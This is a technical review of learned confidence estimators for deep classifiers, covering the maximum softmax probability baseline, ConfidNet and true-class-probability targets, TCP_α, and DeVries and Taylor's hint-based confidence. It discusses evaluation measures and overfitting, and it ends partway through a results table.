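# Learned Confidence Estimators for Deployed Deep Networks: Reliability and Overfitting

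## What a learned confidence estimator is and what overfitting means for it

A learned confidence estimator is a model that scores how likely another model's prediction is to be right, at run time and without access to the true answer. Engineers attach one to a deep network when wrong predictions have serious consequences and people cannot check every prediction by hand. Because the estimator is itself trained, it can overfit, performing well on the data used to build it and poorly on new data.

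Suppose a hospital uses a network to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. The network labels a new photograph "benign". No biopsy has been done to confirm this, and one may never be done if the staff act on the prediction. A second model takes in the photograph, or some of the network's internal numbers, and returns 0.61, its estimate of the probability that "benign" is correct. This is below the hospital's cut-off of 0.80, so the photograph goes to a dermatologist.

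*Improving the Reliability for Confidence Estimation* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2022) calls the network that makes the predictions the task model and the second model the confidence estimator. To build the estimator, an engineer runs the task model on examples with known answers, compares each prediction with the answer, and records a correctness label C, which is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. The estimator then trains on these labels, often by minimising the binary cross-entropy −[C log s + (1 − C) log(1 − s)], where s is its score. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 when the prediction was right and about 2.30 when it was wrong. The labels depend on the task model as much as on the lesions, so if the hospital retrains its network, some of the labels change even for the same photographs.

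The hospital can use the scores in two closely related ways. Failure prediction means ranking or flagging predictions so that staff can catch the wrong ones before acting on them. Selective classification means letting the classifier decline to answer when its confidence is below a threshold, which depends on the cost of declining. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) writes this cost as c, a fraction of the cost of an error. On the same scale, acting on a prediction has an expected cost of one minus the probability that it is right, so the hospital minimizes expected cost by acting when that probability is at least 1 − c. If a dermatologist's time costs a tenth as much as a wrong diagnosis, the hospital should act only on predictions with at least a 90% chance of being right. The hospital doesn't know this probability, so it uses the confidence score in its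 place.

Deployment adds a further difficulty, distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a system was built on and the data it receives in use. The lesions may be of familiar kinds but photographed with a new camera, or they may belong to a disease absent from the training set. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) distinguishes errors caused by such a shift from errors on inputs from the training distribution, a main cause of which is overfitting by the task model.

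### The score that comes for free

A classifier already supplies a confidence score. Its last layer produces a number z_k, called a logit, for each class k, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The network picks the class with the largest probability, and that probability is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The MSP requires no second model or extra labels, so a learned estimator is worth building only if it outperforms the MSP.

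Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, established MSP as the standard comparison. They measured it mainly by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction gets a higher score than a wrong one, where 50% is chance level. MSP had an AUROC of 93% for a classifier with a 5% error rate on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its AUROC was 82% for classifying sentiment in film reviews and 96% for tagging parts of speech in newspaper text.

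The same experiments show why nobody should read MSP as a probability. Wrong predictions on CIFAR-10 had an average MSP of 80%, and a handwritten-digit classifier gave random noise an average MSP of 91%. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute this to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. Zhu and colleagues add a geometric explanation. A misclassified input of a familiar kind tends to lie between two classes, where no class has a high probability, but an input of an unfamiliar kind can lie far out on one side of a single class, where that class gets nearly all the probability.

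Even so, MSP has remained in use. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) calls it a baseline that is "nontrivial to surpass", but for the related task of detecting inputs unlike the training data. Comparing MSP with learned estimators requires direct benchmarks.

### Ranking and calibration

*Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2020) treats ranking and calibration as separate qualities of a confidence score. A score ranks well if right predictions get higher scores than wrong ones, and it is well calibrated if the stated confidence matches the observed accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions with a score of 0.8 are right. Ten invented predictions, sorted by score, are enough to show the difference.

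| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Seven predictions are right and three are wrong, so there are 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction. All seven right predictions score higher than the wrong ones scored 0.80 and 0.76, which gives 14 correctly ordered pairs. Three also score higher than the wrong one scored 0.95, which adds three more. The AUROC is the share of pairs in the correct order, 17/21, or 81%.

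If the classifier abstains on its two least confident predictions, it answers eight of the ten cases (80% coverage) and gets seven right, so accuracy rises from 70% to 87.5%. The scores are therefore useful for ranking predictions, but they are poorly calibrated because the mean confidence of 0.90 exceeds the accuracy of 0.70 by 20 percentage points.

Subtracting 0.20 from every score closes the gap without changing the order, so the AUROC and the accuracy at 80% coverage stay the same. Replacing every score with 0.70 makes the scores perfectly calibrated on these ten predictions, but they can no longer separate right predictions from wrong ones, and the AUROC is 50% (a tie counts as half). Moon and colleagues give the same kind of example, a classifier that outputs 0.5 for everything on a dataset split evenly between two classes.

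Errors can also cancel in the average gap. The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error (ECE), groups predictions into intervals by confidence, takes the absolute gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each interval, and averages these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions. With intervals of width 0.1, the original ten scores have an ECE of 27 points. This is higher than the average gap of 20 points because the three predictions between 0.85 and 0.90 are all correct, so their scores are too low, while most of the other scores are too high.

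In real networks, too, improving calibration can leave ranking unchanged or make it worse. Zhu and colleagues trained classifiers with label smoothing, a technique that improves calibration by setting the training target for the true class slightly below 1. On CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer network, it lowered the AUROC of MSP from 90.1% to 81.4%. Focal loss, another calibration technique, cut the ECE of the same type of network on the harder CIFAR-100 from 15.0 to 5.7 points and left the AUROC unchanged at about 85%. Zhu and colleagues explain that such methods lower confidence in all predictions, including correct ones, and so remove part of the difference in confidence that ranking depends on.

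Whether an estimator needs calibration as well as good ranking depends on how its scores are used. A hospital that sends a dermatologist the tenth of its photographs with the lowest confidence scores needs only good ranking, while one that applies the 1 − c rule directly to the scores also needs calibration.

Three more measures of ranking recur in the literature:

- AUPR-Error is the area under the precision–recall curve when errors are the class to find: precision is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong predictions that the flag catches.
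- The false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate (FPR95) is the share of wrong predictions that slip through when the cut-off is low enough to accept 95% of the right ones. In the example the cut-off has to fall to 0.85 and one error in three gets past.
- The risk–coverage curve plots the error rate on the answered cases against the share answered, and the area under it (AURC) is lower for better scores.

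The list omits plain accuracy because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel explain, a detector that passes everything is nearly always right when errors are rare. AUPR-Error, by contrast, rises with the error rate. In their results, it was higher on CIFAR-100 (62%) than on CIFAR-10 (43%) because the CIFAR-100 classifier made four times as many errors, even though the ranking was better on CIFAR-10 (AUROC of 93% against 87%). AURC also depends on the task model's accuracy, so neither AUPR-Error nor AURC allows a fair comparison of estimators attached to different task models.

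### What an estimator reads and what it learns to output

In their survey, Schotschneider and colleagues sort run-time monitors, both learned and hand-designed, by whether they read the network's input, its hidden-layer activations, or its output. Monitors that read the input can detect obvious anomalies but struggle with subtler ones, such as rare environmental conditions. Hidden layers carry more information about why an error occurs, but using them often takes a lot of computation. Outputs are the simplest to use, but a network can produce highly confident wrong outputs on unfamiliar inputs, and a monitor that reads only the output has little information with which to correct them. They conclude that no single monitor covers every kind of failure.

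Engineers must also choose what the estimator learns to predict. The simplest target is the correctness label. Another is the true-class probability (TCP), the probability the classifier gives to the correct class, which an engineer can compute for any labelled example. Suppose the network gives "benign" 0.55 and "malignant" 0.45, and the lesion is malignant. The correctness label is 0 and the TCP is 0.45, so the TCP also shows that the classifier was close to being right. Moon and colleagues use the share of training passes in which the classifier got an example right as a rough substitute for its probability of being correct on that example. For a task model that outputs a number, such as the distance to an object, the natural target is the size of the error.

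### Four ways an estimator can mislead

The task model's own training set is the easiest source of correctness labels, but a poor one, because the model has already fitted the answers in it. Moon and colleagues note that a classifier grows steadily more biased towards its training data, and that modern networks classify most training examples correctly throughout training. Suppose a network is 99.9% accurate on 50,000 training photographs and 94% accurate on new ones. Its training set yields only 50 errors, a rate of 0.1%, compared with 6% in use. Those few errors may also be unusual cases, such as mislabelled photographs. The network's activations can also differ between examples it has fitted and new ones, so a pattern that accompanies correct answers in training may accompany wrong answers later. Zhu and colleagues warn that estimators that learn from training-set errors may fail when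 the task model makes few or none.

Held-out data, meaning labelled examples used to train neither the task model nor the estimator, removes that distortion, but errors remain scarce. A 95%-accurate task model makes about 100 mistakes on 2,000 held-out photographs. Qu and colleagues point out that with labels this imbalanced, the estimator is likely to give wrong predictions too much confidence, because giving every prediction a high score is already nearly right. A large estimator can also overfit by fitting the 100 mistakes individually instead of learning what they have in common. The scarcity of errors makes evaluation unreliable too. If a test set contains 20 errors, moving one from the lowest confidence score to the highest lowers the AUROC by 5 points.

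An estimator can also learn cues that hold only in one dataset. For example, one clinic in the hospital's data might have used an old camera and also treated the hardest cases. Predictions on grainy pictures would then be wrong more often, and the estimator would learn to give those pictures lower confidence. At another hospital, grain would not predict errors. Qu and colleagues call this "distribution-specific knowledge", and it is hard to notice because the cue does predict errors in the data at hand.

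The remaining kind of overfitting occurs when the people running the evaluation use the test results to choose an estimator's settings, such as which layer it reads, when its training stops, or where the cut-off sits. If they then report those same results, the reported performance is too good. Figures from Zhu and colleagues illustrate this. They tested temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant T before the softmax and, with more than two classes, can change the order of the confidence scores across inputs. They set T once on validation data and once on the test data, openly labelling the latter as the optimal case. For the 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, plain MSP had an AUROC of 90.76%, compared with 90.88% when T was set on the test data and 89.15% when it was set on the validation data. All six combinations of network and dataset show the same order, so the test-tuned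 figures alone would suggest a small but consistent improvement, while the validation-tuned figures show a loss. Zhu and colleagues concluded instead that temperature scaling hardly helps failure prediction. A gap of 1.7 points is also large for overfitting a single constant, and other differences between the two runs may have contributed.

### Which of these are overfitting

Strictly, a model overfits when it does better on the data that shaped it than on fresh data from the same source. Clear cases are choosing settings on the test data and fitting an estimator to each of its 100 errors individually. An estimator that gives everything a high score because errors are rare underfits instead. It has learned too little from the errors and does as badly on its training data as on fresh data.

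When the estimator's labels come from the task model's training set, the overfitting is in the task model. The estimator may fail even if it doesn't overfit its labels, because they record how the task model behaves on answers it has already fitted. In practice the distinction matters little, since fresh labelled examples from the same source expose the problem either way.

Testing on fresh examples from the same source does not reveal that the estimator relies on the grainy camera, because the cue works on those examples too. The estimator fails only at the second hospital, so this is a failure under distribution shift, and only data from another source can reveal it.

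Two findings by Zhu and colleagues make it harder to judge a learned estimator, because they show that MSP, which has no estimator to overfit, can also get worse. Late in the training of a CIFAR-10 classifier, test accuracy kept rising while the AUROC of MSP fell. A learned estimator compared with MSP at that point may have a higher AUROC partly because the task model was trained for too long for MSP to work at its best. They also corrupted the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 types of noise, blur, simulated weather and digital distortion, each at five strengths. Averaged over all of them, the AUROC of MSP for the 110-layer network was 79.9%, against 90.1% on clean images. If an estimator's AUROC falls by ten points on the same corrupted images, that drop alone is not evidence that the estimator overfitted, since MSP's AUROC fell by at least as much.

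## ConfidNet: predicting the probability of the true class

ConfidNet is a small network that reads a classifier's internal features and estimates the true-class probability (TCP), which is the probability the classifier gave to the correct class. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* because MSP, the largest softmax output, tends to be high whether the prediction is right or wrong. TCP equals MSP when the prediction is right, but is lower and often close to zero when it is wrong. Ranking predictions by TCP instead of MSP would therefore move errors down without lowering the scores of correct predictions. The correct class is unknown at run time, so ConfidNet learns to predict TCP from labelled examples.

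### Two stages of training

Training starts from a finished classifier. Corbière and colleagues freeze its weights and attach five dense layers to its penultimate layer, which holds the last features before the logits. A sigmoid function keeps the final output ĉ between 0 and 1. They then run N labelled images through the frozen classifier, look up the probability it gives the correct class of each one, and adjust only the new layers to minimise the mean squared error:

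L = (1/N) Σ (ĉ(xᵢ) − TCP(xᵢ, yᵢ))²

If an image has a TCP of 0.35 and ConfidNet outputs 0.60, the squared error for that image is 0.0625.

In the second stage, they copy the encoder, the part of the classifier that computes the features, and train the copy together with the five layers. The classifier still uses the original encoder, so its predictions do not change. They switch off dropout, which randomly zeroes activations in training, and lower the learning rate so that the copy does not drift too far from the original. Fine-tuning with dropout on brought no improvement. The second encoder roughly doubles the computation for each image.

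In Corbière's doctoral thesis, *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), the first stage lasts 100 passes through the data, and the second lasts only a few, at a learning rate at least a hundred times lower. In both stages, Corbière kept the weights with the best AUPR-Error on a validation set made up of a tenth of the original training images. Even a ConfidNet that learns from the classifier's training set therefore needs some held-out labels.

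### What TCP guarantees

A prediction must be right if TCP is above 1/2 and wrong if TCP is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes. When TCP is above 1/2, the other classes share less than 1/2 between them, so the true class has the highest probability and the classifier picks it. When the classifier picks the true class, TCP is the highest of K probabilities that add up to 1, so it must be at least 1/K.

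With ten classes the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.1, and a prediction with a TCP between them may be right or wrong. Suppose a classifier is given an image of a cat and assigns 0.35 to "cat" and 0.60 to "dog", so its prediction is wrong and has a TCP of 0.35. It is then given an image of a ship and assigns 0.30 to "ship" and at most 0.10 to each of the other nine classes, so its prediction is right and has a TCP of 0.30. TCP ranks the wrong prediction above the right one, although by a smaller margin than MSP does (0.60 against 0.30).

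The overlap runs from 0.01 to 0.5 with 100 classes and disappears with two, where both thresholds are 0.5. Corbière and colleagues found very little actual overlap on CIFAR-10. They suggest overconfidence may explain this, since TCP is close to 1 or 0 when a network puts nearly all its probability on one class.

Corbière and colleagues also tried a ratio variant, TCP divided by MSP. The target is exactly 1 for every correct prediction and below 1 for every wrong one. The ship's target is 1 and the cat's is 0.35/0.60, or about 0.58. They expected this target to be harder to learn, because the network has to output the same value for every correct prediction, however easy or hard the image.

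These guarantees hold for TCP itself, but ConfidNet outputs an estimate of TCP, which can fall on the wrong side of either threshold. Corbière's thesis gives an example from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The classifier classified a 3 as a 9 with an MSP of 0.93, so the TCP was at most 0.07, below the 1/10 threshold that guarantees an error. ConfidNet estimated the TCP at 0.74, well above the 1/2 threshold at which an actual TCP would guarantee a correct prediction.

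Better training can't fully close this gap, because the features do not determine the true class. Squared error is lowest when the output equals the average TCP of all images with the same features. Suppose the hospital's classifier gives a group of photographs with the same features 0.90 for "benign" and 0.10 for "malignant", and 70% of these lesions are benign. TCP is 0.90 for the benign lesions and 0.10 for the malignant ones, so the best output is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.66. This matches neither the TCP of any photograph in the group nor the 0.70 probability that "benign" is correct.

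ConfidNet's score is useful for ranking but is not a calibrated probability. In Corbière's thesis, its expected calibration error on CIFAR-100 was 15.6 points, better than MSP's 22.4 but far worse than the 5.2 of MSP after temperature scaling. On SVHN, where MSP was already well calibrated, ConfidNet raised the error from 0.5 to 1.1 points.

### Results on six classifiers

Corbière and colleagues tested ConfidNet on two classifiers for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and one each for SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CamVid. CamVid is a set of road scenes in which the network classifies every pixel. In the 2019 results, ConfidNet did better throughout. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020) reports averages over five runs for the first five classifiers, and Corbière's thesis adds CamVid. The table gives these averages in per cent.

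| Dataset and classifier | AUPR-Error, MSP | AUPR-Error, ConfidNet | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 47.25 | 59.72 | 97.28 | 97.89 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 36.08 | 45.45 | 98.49 | 98.72 |
| SVHN, small convolutional | 46.20 | 48.64 | 92.93 | 93.15 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 48.37 | 53.72 | 91.18 | 92.05 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 71.30 | 73.55 | 85.85 | 87.17 |
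| CamVid, SegNet | 48.53 | 50.51 | 84.42 | 85.02 |

ConfidNet improves on MSP by 2 to 12 points in AUPR-Error and by 0.2 to 1.3 points in AUROC. Both comparisons are fair because the two methods score the same predictions. When errors are rare, a few dozen correct predictions with low scores can greatly reduce precision among the predictions flagged as errors while hardly changing AUROC, so improvements on the small digit classifiers show up mainly in AUPR-Error.

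Results on these small sets of errors also vary between runs. In 2019, ConfidNet's AUPR-Error on the first MNIST classifier was almost 20 points higher than MSP's. Over five runs the gap was 12.5 points, mostly because MSP scored much higher than in 2019.

Corbière and colleagues' claim that ConfidNet outperformed the other methods in every setting holds for AUPR-Error and AUROC, but not for every measure they report. On CIFAR-100, Monte Carlo dropout, which leaves dropout on at run time and averages many passes through the network, had a better area under the risk–coverage curve than ConfidNet (0.101 against 0.108, where lower is better). Averaging also changes the classifier's predictions, and after a correction for accuracy the two methods were about level.

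ConfidNet's second encoder doubles the computation of a single classifier, so the thesis also compares it with the MSP of two classifiers whose outputs are averaged. ConfidNet scored higher on all five image-classification benchmarks. It led by up to 16 points on AUPR-Error, but this measure rises with the error rate, and averaging two networks usually removes some errors, so part of the lead may come from the difference in error rates. On AUROC it led by only 0.05 to 0.65 points, which is weak evidence that ConfidNet uses the extra computation better than a second classifier does.

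The split of ConfidNet's gain between the five added layers and fine-tuning the encoder varies by dataset. On the first MNIST classifier, the added layers alone raised AUPR-Error from 47.3% to 58.4%, and fine-tuning added 1.3 points. On CIFAR-10, the layers raised it from 48.4% to 50.2%, and fine-tuning added another 3.5 points. On CIFAR-100, the layers alone reached 71.30%, the same as MSP, so the whole gain came from fine-tuning. An engineer who attaches a small head to a frozen classifier like this one, to save computation, may see no improvement over MSP.

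TCP also has to beat a simpler target, the correctness label. Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet on correctness labels with binary cross-entropy and compared the AUPR-Error of the two versions in single runs:

| Dataset | MSP | Correctness labels | TCP | Ratio variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 48.18 | 50.00 | 50.72 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.36 | 47.95 | 49.94 | 48.78 |
| CamVid | 48.53 | 48.96 | 50.51 | 51.35 |

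TCP won all three comparisons, by 0.7 to 2.0 points, but on SVHN and CIFAR-10 training on correctness labels alone gave more than half of the gain over MSP. A loss that concentrates on hard examples and one that trains directly on ranking both did worse than plain correctness labels on these two datasets. Corbière and colleagues conjecture that TCP helps because it gives each prediction a graded score instead of only marking it right or wrong, and that this matters most when errors are few. The ratio variant beat TCP only on CamVid, where every pixel is an example and there are many errors.

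The evidence that TCP is a better training target than correctness labels is weak. The 2020 version repeats the single-run figures for SVHN and CIFAR-10, although its other experiments have five runs. On SVHN, ConfidNet's AUPR-Error had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points across runs, which is larger than the 0.7-point difference between the two targets.

### Too few training errors

In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019), all three reviewers raised the same concern about training ConfidNet on the classifier's own training set. Reviewer 2 pointed out that engineers often train networks until they make no training errors. When an example is classified correctly, the true class is the predicted class, so TCP equals MSP. If the classifier makes no training errors, ConfidNet's target is therefore the MSP on every training image,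 and the best it can do is copy a score the classifier already provides.

A few training errors do little to help ConfidNet learn how TCP differs from MSP. In the earlier example of 50,000 training photographs with 50 errors, TCP and MSP are identical on the other 49,950. If ConfidNet copies MSP, and the 50 errors have an MSP of 0.90 and a TCP of 0.05, its mean squared error is 50 × 0.85² / 50,000, or about 0.0007, so learning to predict TCP correctly on the errors would barely reduce the loss.

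The averaging argument leads to the same conclusion. If "benign" is right for 99.9% of the training photographs with certain features, the best output for them is 0.899, almost the same as the MSP of 0.90. If "benign" is right for only 70% of new photographs with those features, the output should have been 0.66. ConfidNet has learned its task correctly, but from labels that overstate how well the classifier performs in use.

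The obvious remedy is to train ConfidNet on held-out data, as Reviewers 1, 2 and 3 all suggested. Corbière and colleagues tried this with the validation set, and in most cases the results got worse. Over five runs, AUPR-Error fell from 59.7% to 38.2% on the first MNIST classifier, from 45.5% to 31.9% on the second, and from 48.6% to 43.2% on SVHN. The three lower figures are also below those of plain MSP, so on these datasets the validation-trained ConfidNet was worse than having no learned estimator. AUPR-Error fell by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and rose by 0.3 on CIFAR-100, a gain smaller than the variation between runs.

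This experiment changed the amount of data as well as its source, so it does not show that training labels are better than held-out ones. The validation set was a ninth of the size of the remaining training set. As Corbière and colleagues explain, the MNIST classifiers were more than 97% accurate on both sets, so the smaller set did not contain more errors to learn from.

CIFAR-100 is the more informative case. The classifier was 95.56% accurate on its 45,000 training images and 65.96% accurate on the 5,000 validation images, so it made about 2,000 training errors and 1,700 validation errors. With similar numbers of errors to learn from, ConfidNet did as well when trained on the validation set, which has a ninth as many images. Corbière and colleagues expect held-out training to work better for classifiers of low or medium accuracy. They rejected a larger validation set because it would have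 left fewer images for training the classifier. Out-of-fold predictions avoid that trade-off but require training several classifiers.

The reviewers' later comments partly describe the authors' reply. Reviewer 3 considered the concern about held-out training addressed and wrote that the authors had described the difficulty of using it on small datasets. The reviewer recommended concentrating on large datasets, where the authors' preliminary results looked more interesting. Reviewer 2 welcomed the new validation-set results and asked the authors to note that there might be better ways to use such data without losing accuracy.

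Reviewer 2 was less convinced by TCP itself. The reviewer estimated its advantage over correctness labels at about 0 to 2 points on three datasets and judged the difference not statistically significant, even at p = 0.1. Reviewer 1 still thought the gains over the baselines were modest. But both raised their scores to 7 and voted to accept. In 2020, Corbière and colleagues wrote that the method was limited by the number of training errors available, and suggested aggressive data augmentation to generate more.

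Reviewers 2 and 3 also asked how ConfidNet behaves when the test data differ from the training data. The 2020 version addresses distribution shift in a different task, adapting a segmentation network trained on labelled video-game images to real street images. Corbière and colleagues used ConfidNet to choose which of the network's own predictions on the real images were reliable enough to serve as labels for retraining. They warned that ConfidNet's estimates could "suffer dramatically" on these images, so they added a second network that classified images as real or synthetic from their maps of confidence scores, and trained ConfidNet to make it misclassify them. This raised the retrained network's segmentation score, the mean overlap between predicted and true regions, from 47.6% to 49.0%. The experiment shows that ConfidNet can help under shift with extra training, but it doesn't measure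 how well an unmodified ConfidNet detects errors under shift.

### A target that separates right from wrong

In *TCP_α*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) keep ConfidNet's small trained head on a frozen classifier but change what the head learns. They object to TCP because its values for right and wrong predictions overlap. The ratio variant has another weakness, because it gives a narrow mistake nearly the same target as a correct prediction. If the classifier gives the wrong class 0.50 and the true class 0.49, the ratio is 0.98.

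Their target, TCP_α, is 1 for every correct prediction. For a wrong one it is

TCP_α = TCP / (MSP + TCP + α)

where α is a constant of zero or more. The denominator keeps the targets for errors well below 1. When the prediction is wrong, MSP is larger than TCP and the two add up to at most 1, so TCP is below 1/2. Replacing MSP with the smaller TCP shows that the target is less than TCP / (2 TCP + α). This expression is at its largest when TCP is 1/2, where it equals 1 / (2(1 + α)). Even with α at zero, then, every error has a target below 0.5, however many classes there are. The table compares the targets for the cat, the narrow mistake and the ship, with ten classes and α = 0.1.

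| Target | Cat (wrong) | Narrow mistake (wrong) | Ship (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Ratio variant | 0.58 | 0.98 | 1 |
| TCP_α | 0.33 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Correctness label | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The correctness label separates correct predictions from errors by a wider margin than TCP_α does, so separation can't be the only reason to use TCP_α. Unlike the label, TCP_α grades errors from narrow to gross. As α grows, its targets for errors shrink towards 0 and it approaches the correctness label. As with TCP, the proof applies to the targets, not to the head's estimates of them.

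Singh and colleagues tested the target on recordings of Indian classical concerts. A classifier sorted 30-second excerpts into 12 ragas, the melodic frameworks of this music, and made about one error for every eight correct predictions. They trained each head with ordinary regression and, separately, with a method that put 20 errors in every batch of 64 examples, reusing errors as needed, and gave more weight to errors from classes with few errors. The table shows AUPR-Error and AUROC in per cent.

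| Score | AUPR-Error, ordinary | AUROC, ordinary | AUPR-Error, balanced batches | AUROC, balanced batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP (no training) | 50.59 | 83.60 | – | – |
| TCP | 25.35 | 85.11 | 83.13 | 97.37 |
| Ratio variant | 32.64 | 81.74 | 76.01 | 92.74 |
| TCP_α | 74.30 | 91.26 | 95.96 | 99.46 |

With ordinary training, the TCP head had half the AUPR-Error of MSP. Balanced batches raised it by 58 points, more than changing the target did with either kind of training. Results with correctness labels also suggest that the batches mattered more than the target. A head trained on those labels, apparently without balanced batches, had an AUPR-Error of only 25.9%. A head trained on TCP_α with balanced batches and α = 5 reached 90.4%, although this target is almost a correctness label, since its value is below 0.09 for all the errors.

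Reusing errors is not enough by itself. When Singh and colleagues added duplicate errors to the training data, AUPR-Error fell from 74.3% to 29.9%. They attribute this to overfitting to the same few errors. Overfitting may be part of the reason, but the explanation is incomplete because the balanced batches also repeat errors.

The 99.46% AUROC may not hold in use. Singh and colleagues tried seven values of α and seven batch ratios, and their figures for the best combination also appear in the main comparison, so they seem to have chosen the settings using the same results they report. AUPR-Error also changes by about five points between neighbouring values of α, with no clear trend, so part of the best combination's lead is probably luck.

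Comparisons between the trained heads are safer than comparisons with MSP, which may have been evaluated on a different set of predictions. The false-positive rates of MSP and the four other scores that need no trained head are all multiples of 0.25 points, as a test set with 400 errors would produce. The trained heads' rates, such as 1.60 and 12.24, do not fit 400 errors. Interpolation could explain this, but if the two groups' error rates differ, their AUPR-Error values are not directly comparable, because AUPR-Error depends on the error rate.

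Singh and colleagues also do not state whether the errors used to train the head came from the classifier's training set or from held-out data. The rate of one error in nine matches the classifier's reported score of 0.89 (macro-F1, an average over classes that balances precision and recall), which suggests that the classifier had not memorised those examples. If so, the experiment covers the case in which correct predictions outnumber errors, but does not test the harder case in which the classifier makes almost no errors on its training data.

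A second task gives a cleaner test, because Singh and colleagues kept the settings they had chosen for ragas. The classifier labelled vocal ornaments frame by frame in recordings of one singer. TCP_α had an AUPR-Error of 86.0%, against 81.6% for correctness labels, 76.6% for TCP and 43.3% for MSP. TCP_α led correctness labels by only 4.4 points. Correctness labels also beat TCP, whereas Corbière and colleagues had found that TCP did better on images.

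Singh and colleagues also applied the raga classifier and its head, unchanged, to a second collection of concert recordings. The head's AUROC fell from 99.46% to 62.61%, below MSP's 80.61% on the new collection. At the cut-off that accepted 95% of the correct predictions, the head also accepted 87.5% of the errors, compared with 73.4% for MSP. They then fine-tuned the head on 5% of the new collection's labelled training examples, and its AUROC rose to 98.21%. Such a large recovery from so few labels would be useful in practice if the test excerpts came from different recordings than the fine-tuning excerpts. If both sets included excerpts from the same concerts, the head could have learned which recordings the classifier gets wrong, which would not help with a new concert.

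## Confidence trained together with the classifier

ConfidNet adds a confidence score to an already trained classifier. In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, DeVries and Taylor (2018) instead trained the two together, with a single loss and no correctness labels. During training, their network can receive part of the correct answer in return for a penalty, and its confidence is the share of the answer it does not receive. They compare this to an exam in which students can ask for hints but lose marks for each one, so their requests show which questions they were unsure about.

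### Hints and their price

The network has a second output, c, alongside its class probabilities p. Like ConfidNet's score, c comes from dense layers attached to the penultimate layer and lies between 0 and 1. The training loss uses a mixture of the network's probabilities and the correct answer y, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others:

p′ = c·p + (1 − c)·y

At c = 1 there is no hint, and at c = 0 the mixture is simply the correct answer. Since c = 0 on every example would bring the classification loss to zero, a second term penalises low confidence:

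L = −log p′(true class) − λ log c

Suppose the network gives the true class a probability of 0.2, with c = 0.3 and λ = 0.5. The mixture is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.76, which gives a classification loss of 0.27. The penalty is 0.5 × 1.20 = 0.60, so the total is about 0.88, compared with 1.61 without the hint. If the true class already had a probability of 0.9, the same hint would raise the loss from 0.11 to 0.63. Training therefore lowers c on examples the network gets badly wrong and raises it on those it gets right. At run time there is no true label to mix in, and c serves as the confidence score.

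The value of c also depends strongly on λ. If training could set c separately for each example, the loss would be lowest at c = λ / ((1 + λ)(1 − p)), capped at 1, where p is the probability of the true class. For the example with p = 0.2, the best c is 0.42 when λ is 0.5 and 0.11 when λ is 0.1, although the class probabilities are the same. In practice the network has to compute c from features, without knowing the true class, so c follows this formula only loosely.

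When DeVries and Taylor first tried the method, c often drifted to 1 for every example as training went on. They therefore introduced a budget β for the average of −log c. After each weight update, they raise λ if the average is above β, which penalizes hints more heavily, and lower λ if it is below. Their main experiments use β = 0.3, which keeps the geometric mean of c on the training data near e^(−0.3), or 0.74. They found that any β between 0.1 and 1.0 worked about equally well for detecting unfamiliar images, but the mean falls from 0.90 to 0.37 as β increases over that range.

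### When the network stops making training errors

DeVries and Taylor report that high-capacity networks trained on small datasets often learn to classify every training example correctly. The network then has no errors to learn low confidence from, and it starts to give low confidence to inputs it should classify easily. The same shortage of training errors limits ConfidNet, but at worst ConfidNet learns to reproduce MSP.

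The budget probably explains why c fails in this way. While the average penalty is below β, λ keeps falling until using hints lowers the loss on some images. If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.99 on every training image, this happens once λ drops below about 0.01. The low confidence then has to fall on correctly classified images, because the network makes no errors on the training set.

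DeVries and Taylor randomly crop and flip the training images and mask out random patches to keep some examples difficult. They also give hints on only half of each batch, because networks relied on hints instead of learning complex boundaries between classes. Errors on the other half still correct the classifier at full strength. With both measures, classification error stayed within about 0.2 percentage points of that of ordinary networks. They don't give results with and without each measure, so it is unclear how much either contributes.

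### Results on unfamiliar images

DeVries and Taylor mainly tested whether c is lower on images from outside the training distribution. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 or SVHN and mixed the test images with images of other objects and scenes from three other datasets. Here AUROC and FPR95 measure how well familiar images are separated from unfamiliar ones, rather than correct predictions from wrong ones. The table gives percentages averaged over five runs.

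| Training data and network | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, learned c | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, learned c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 40.9 | 28.9 | 94.1 | 95.3 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 36.1 | 23.3 | 92.9 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG13 | 41.6 | 19.2 | 93.9 | 97.1 |
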